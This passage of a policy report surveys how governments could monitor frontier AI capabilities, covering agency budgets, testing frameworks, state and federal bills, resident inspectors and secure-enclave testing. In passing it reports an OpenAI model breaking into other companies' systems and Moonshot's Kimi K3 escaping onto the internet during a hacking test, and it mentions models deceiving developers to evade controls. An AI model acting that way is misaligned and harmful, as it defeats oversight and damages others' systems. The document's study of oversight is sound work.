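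The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In August 2024, under an earlier name, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year, about what AISI receives. The authors' organisation, the Institute for Progress, has also proposed a staff of 184. A House draft bill would authorise $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

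Either budget could cover the 40-person monitor estimated earlier to cost $20 million a year. But CAISI would have other work, and a shortage of testers would weaken any law that relied on its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a rule requiring a government test is effective only if the agency can keep up with every frontier release.

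The current US system is based on an executive order from June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the order continues the voluntary approach but creates a classified government assessment. Officials finalised the testing framework that summer and showed it only to a few companies.

Transformer, relying partly on an Axios report, describes several of the framework's terms. The framework covers models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" but defines neither term clearly. It exempts open-weight models, although the administration was reportedly reconsidering this. Companies are encouraged to wait until a model is close to release before sharing it, and their employees can't use the model once they have shared it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed out that companies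 might respond by using earlier, less safe versions internally.

These terms suit a final check before release, but a capability monitor would get its information too late. Fist and colleagues mention a 30-day early-access programme for the government. Thirty days before the general release of Fable 5, Anthropic's staff had already been using a model of the same class for 75 days.

Supporters and opponents of regulation criticised the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which is sceptical of regulation, said the government had "no good reason to hide how the program works". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that outsiders can't hold companies to rules they haven't seen. Organisations from the left and right asked for the framework in a joint letter, and a group of Democratic senators also asked for it.

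Neither Transformer nor Semafor gives the administration's reasons for withholding it. Chilson accepts that there may be good reason to classify the benchmark, but this doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers or when companies should submit them.

The White House has since added another body, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on the risks of hacking, biological harm and loss of control (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In early December, it gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Such a short deadline favours auditors the companies already know.

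### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers than either AISI or CAISI. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many worked on matters other than testing. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an interface, or to its source code. Enforcement began in August 2026.

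But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it leaves much the same gap for internal models as the Code of Practice does.

### Reports that the law already requires

Several laws already require companies to send information to officials or publish it. The last column of the table shows how much a model's ability could grow between regular reports if it doubled every four months.

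| Law | What a monitor could use | Timing | Growth between reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Every 3 months; incidents within 15 days | 1.7-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Incident reports | Within 72 hours | No fixed interval |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Reports on the most capable released models | Before release, then at least every 6 months, with exceptions | 2.8-fold |
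| Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | Published summaries of independent audits | Every year | 8-fold |

Only the EU reports are likely to contain test results that a monitor could compare over time. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the Illinois audits will check compliance at developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A company could pass an audit by following its own safety plan, even if its latest model was far more capable than its previous one.

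The state laws may also miss important incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the laws generally count an incident as reportable only if it causes actual harm, such as death or injury, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. Fist and colleagues say neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that its model had broken into other companies' systems.

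California may go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a November report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, that calls for independent monitors inside AI companies and emergency shutdown orders. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January.

### Anthropic's proposal

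Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes federal rules for large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. At least every six months, companies would publish a risk report summarising the abilities of every model they sell and of any substantially riskier model they use internally. Within six months of the law's passage, they would also have to start using independent evaluators, who would have access to their most capable models and publish a review of each report.

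An agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, so that companies can't pick the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic also says a government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself.

The framework is less definite about blocking a dangerous model. In one version, the agency could act only if a company had skipped a required report, used an unqualified evaluator, given the evaluator too little time or access, or received a finding of significant catastrophic risk. Its own assessment of the risk would not be enough. This would limit political abuse, but officials might have to wait for an evaluator to finish even if a classified test had already shown the danger.

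In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

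Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise it.

### Three bills before Congress

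Voluntary access has lost much of its political support. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

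| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators |
| Point of control | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Tests before internal or external use |
| Government evaluators inside companies | No | No | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to a bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's figure. Fist and colleagues report that the July version required periodic confidential reports on risks from internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours. The sponsor has since revised the bill.

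The MONITOR Act is stricter about releases, but a company could still use a model internally for months before getting approval to release it. The Act's sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, has also supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies, and says in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require this of all companies.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most for capability monitoring, because its evaluators could test a model before a company's own staff used it widely. Companies would also face civil penalties, and states could pass stronger laws, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

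Its main weakness is delay. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, AI abilities would grow about 23-fold if they kept doubling every four months, and sixfold even if they doubled every seven months.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, officials would need either much more precise tests or a long record of readings. Suppose a company's capability index could rise by at most 0.15 points a month, and each reading had a standard error of 0.2. A company that improved by 0.1 points a month would be within the limit. But if officials compared two readings taken three months apart, measurement error would give the company about a 30% chance of appearing to exceed it. With readings a year apart, the chance would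 be under 2%.

A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track capability trends, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. The bill focuses on how far AI systems can develop their successors without human help.

### Resident inspectors

Nuclear regulation is a model for government evaluators who work inside companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two full-time inspectors at every operating nuclear power site. They can inspect the plant without notice and call in specialists. The commission pays their salaries and recovers most of its costs through fees on the industry. It also limits how long inspectors can stay at one site so that they don't become too close to the staff.

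AI companies could host inspectors in the same way. They would do much the same work as embedded evaluators, but with a legal right to see every internal model and choose which checkpoint to test. A central team could run the tests remotely, so each company would need only two inspectors, or 12 across six companies.

Inspectors would find it harder to judge an AI company than a nuclear plant. A reactor's design changes little from year to year, and its licence sets numerical limits on conditions such as temperature and pressure. AI companies change their models constantly, and regulators have no agreed limits to enforce. A company can also spread its work across several data centres, some of them abroad. Because AI companies pay far more than governments, inspectors would need the same waiting periods as private evaluators.

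### Whether a state is independent

Governments don't depend on AI companies for money, but they do buy AI. Transformer cites a CNBC report that ChatGPT accounted for 88% of AI software spending by House of Representatives offices over the previous year. An agency that relies on a model may be reluctant to publish evidence that the model is dangerous.

Governments also want their own companies to win. Fist and colleagues would have CAISI both test AI models and advise on export controls. Combining these roles is efficient, but it gives other countries a reason to doubt CAISI's results on Chinese models. Outsiders can check those results if the models have open weights.

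A government's priorities can also change quickly. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* describes how the Trump administration dismantled much of its predecessor's AI safety policy, then rebuilt a form of early testing under national security pressure. A monitor needs many years of results, so it would benefit from multi-year funding and a director whom a new administration can't easily replace. It could also publish its results on dates fixed in advance, as statistical offices do, to make it harder for politicians to delay bad news.

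Secrecy is a harder problem, because a government that uses AI for hacking may not want rivals to know what its best models can do. A government that can block models could also punish a company it dislikes by blocking that company's models. Anthropic proposes that the agency hold all equally capable models to the same standards and that companies be able to challenge its decisions in court. Both safeguards would work better if the agency published its rules and recorded its evidence.

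### Mixed designs

A government could also guarantee access by law and license private evaluators to do most of the tests. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act proposed this arrangement, with CAISI licensing the evaluators.

Andrew Freedman, head of the policy organisation Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. He wants a competitive market of independent verifiers accountable for real-world results. The Institute for Security and Technology counters that this would mean building a new industry from scratch. It thinks a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to cover.

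Competition would reward accuracy only if companies didn't choose their own evaluators. MINT Lab reports that Brundage has suggested letting companies pay for an audit but not select the auditor.

The government could also repeat some tests itself. Suppose an evaluator tested 50 checkpoints and understated the scores of ten. If the agency retested five at random, it would have about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The agency should also keep the tasks and the full archive of results, so that the trend data can continue if an evaluator loses its licence or closes. Government laboratories would still need to run the classified tests.

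### An international body

A national monitor can test foreign models once they are on sale, but it can't require a foreign company to share its internal models. Countries could pool their access. The US, the UK and eight other members founded an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, but China was not among them. Fist and colleagues recommend that national institutes work together on ways to verify AI development, and that the US use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare for verification.

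*The Closing Window* explains why countries might need to monitor each other's AI capabilities. A country that slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint would require each side to check on the other. Those checks could mean inspecting military data centres, which governments may refuse to allow. A capability monitor needs much less access, because it can start by comparing test results for models that each country has agreed to submit.

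The first practical problem is that a Chinese company would want to protect its weights, and foreign testers their private tasks. A secure enclave could protect both. Google took part in a trial of one in the summer of 2026, which MINT Lab describes:

1. The model's owner and the tester agree on what code a protected computer will run.
2. Each sends its encrypted material to that computer: the weights from the owner, and the questions from the tester.
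3. The computer runs the test and gives the answers to the tester.

AVERI used the method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that fits on one AI chip. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. The computing overhead was under 5%, but lawyers and engineers had to do much more work to agree on the contracts and the code.

This method would need improvement before rival states could trust it. The testers couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped confirm that the computer was secure. A US agency would be unlikely to accept the same assurance from a Chinese cloud company. The method also can't show that a company has submitted its strongest model.

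Chinese developers would need a reason to take part. China already requires some AI services to pass a security assessment before release, so the idea of testing is familiar. Transformer relays reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped onto the internet during a hacking test, and that Chinese officials feared the US might use Mythos as an offensive weapon. A shared record could help China judge American models as well as its own.

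Any agreement would have to be reciprocal, with American companies submitting comparable models to the same tests. A trusted Chinese organisation such as Concordia AI could run the tests in China. Both governments would also have to agree not to base sanctions on the results. The US has already considered sanctioning Chinese developers of open models, and a company that feared sanctions would have little reason to reveal a dangerous ability. Until there is an agreement, an international monitor could cover released Chinese models but would learn about internal ones only when their developers chose to publish.
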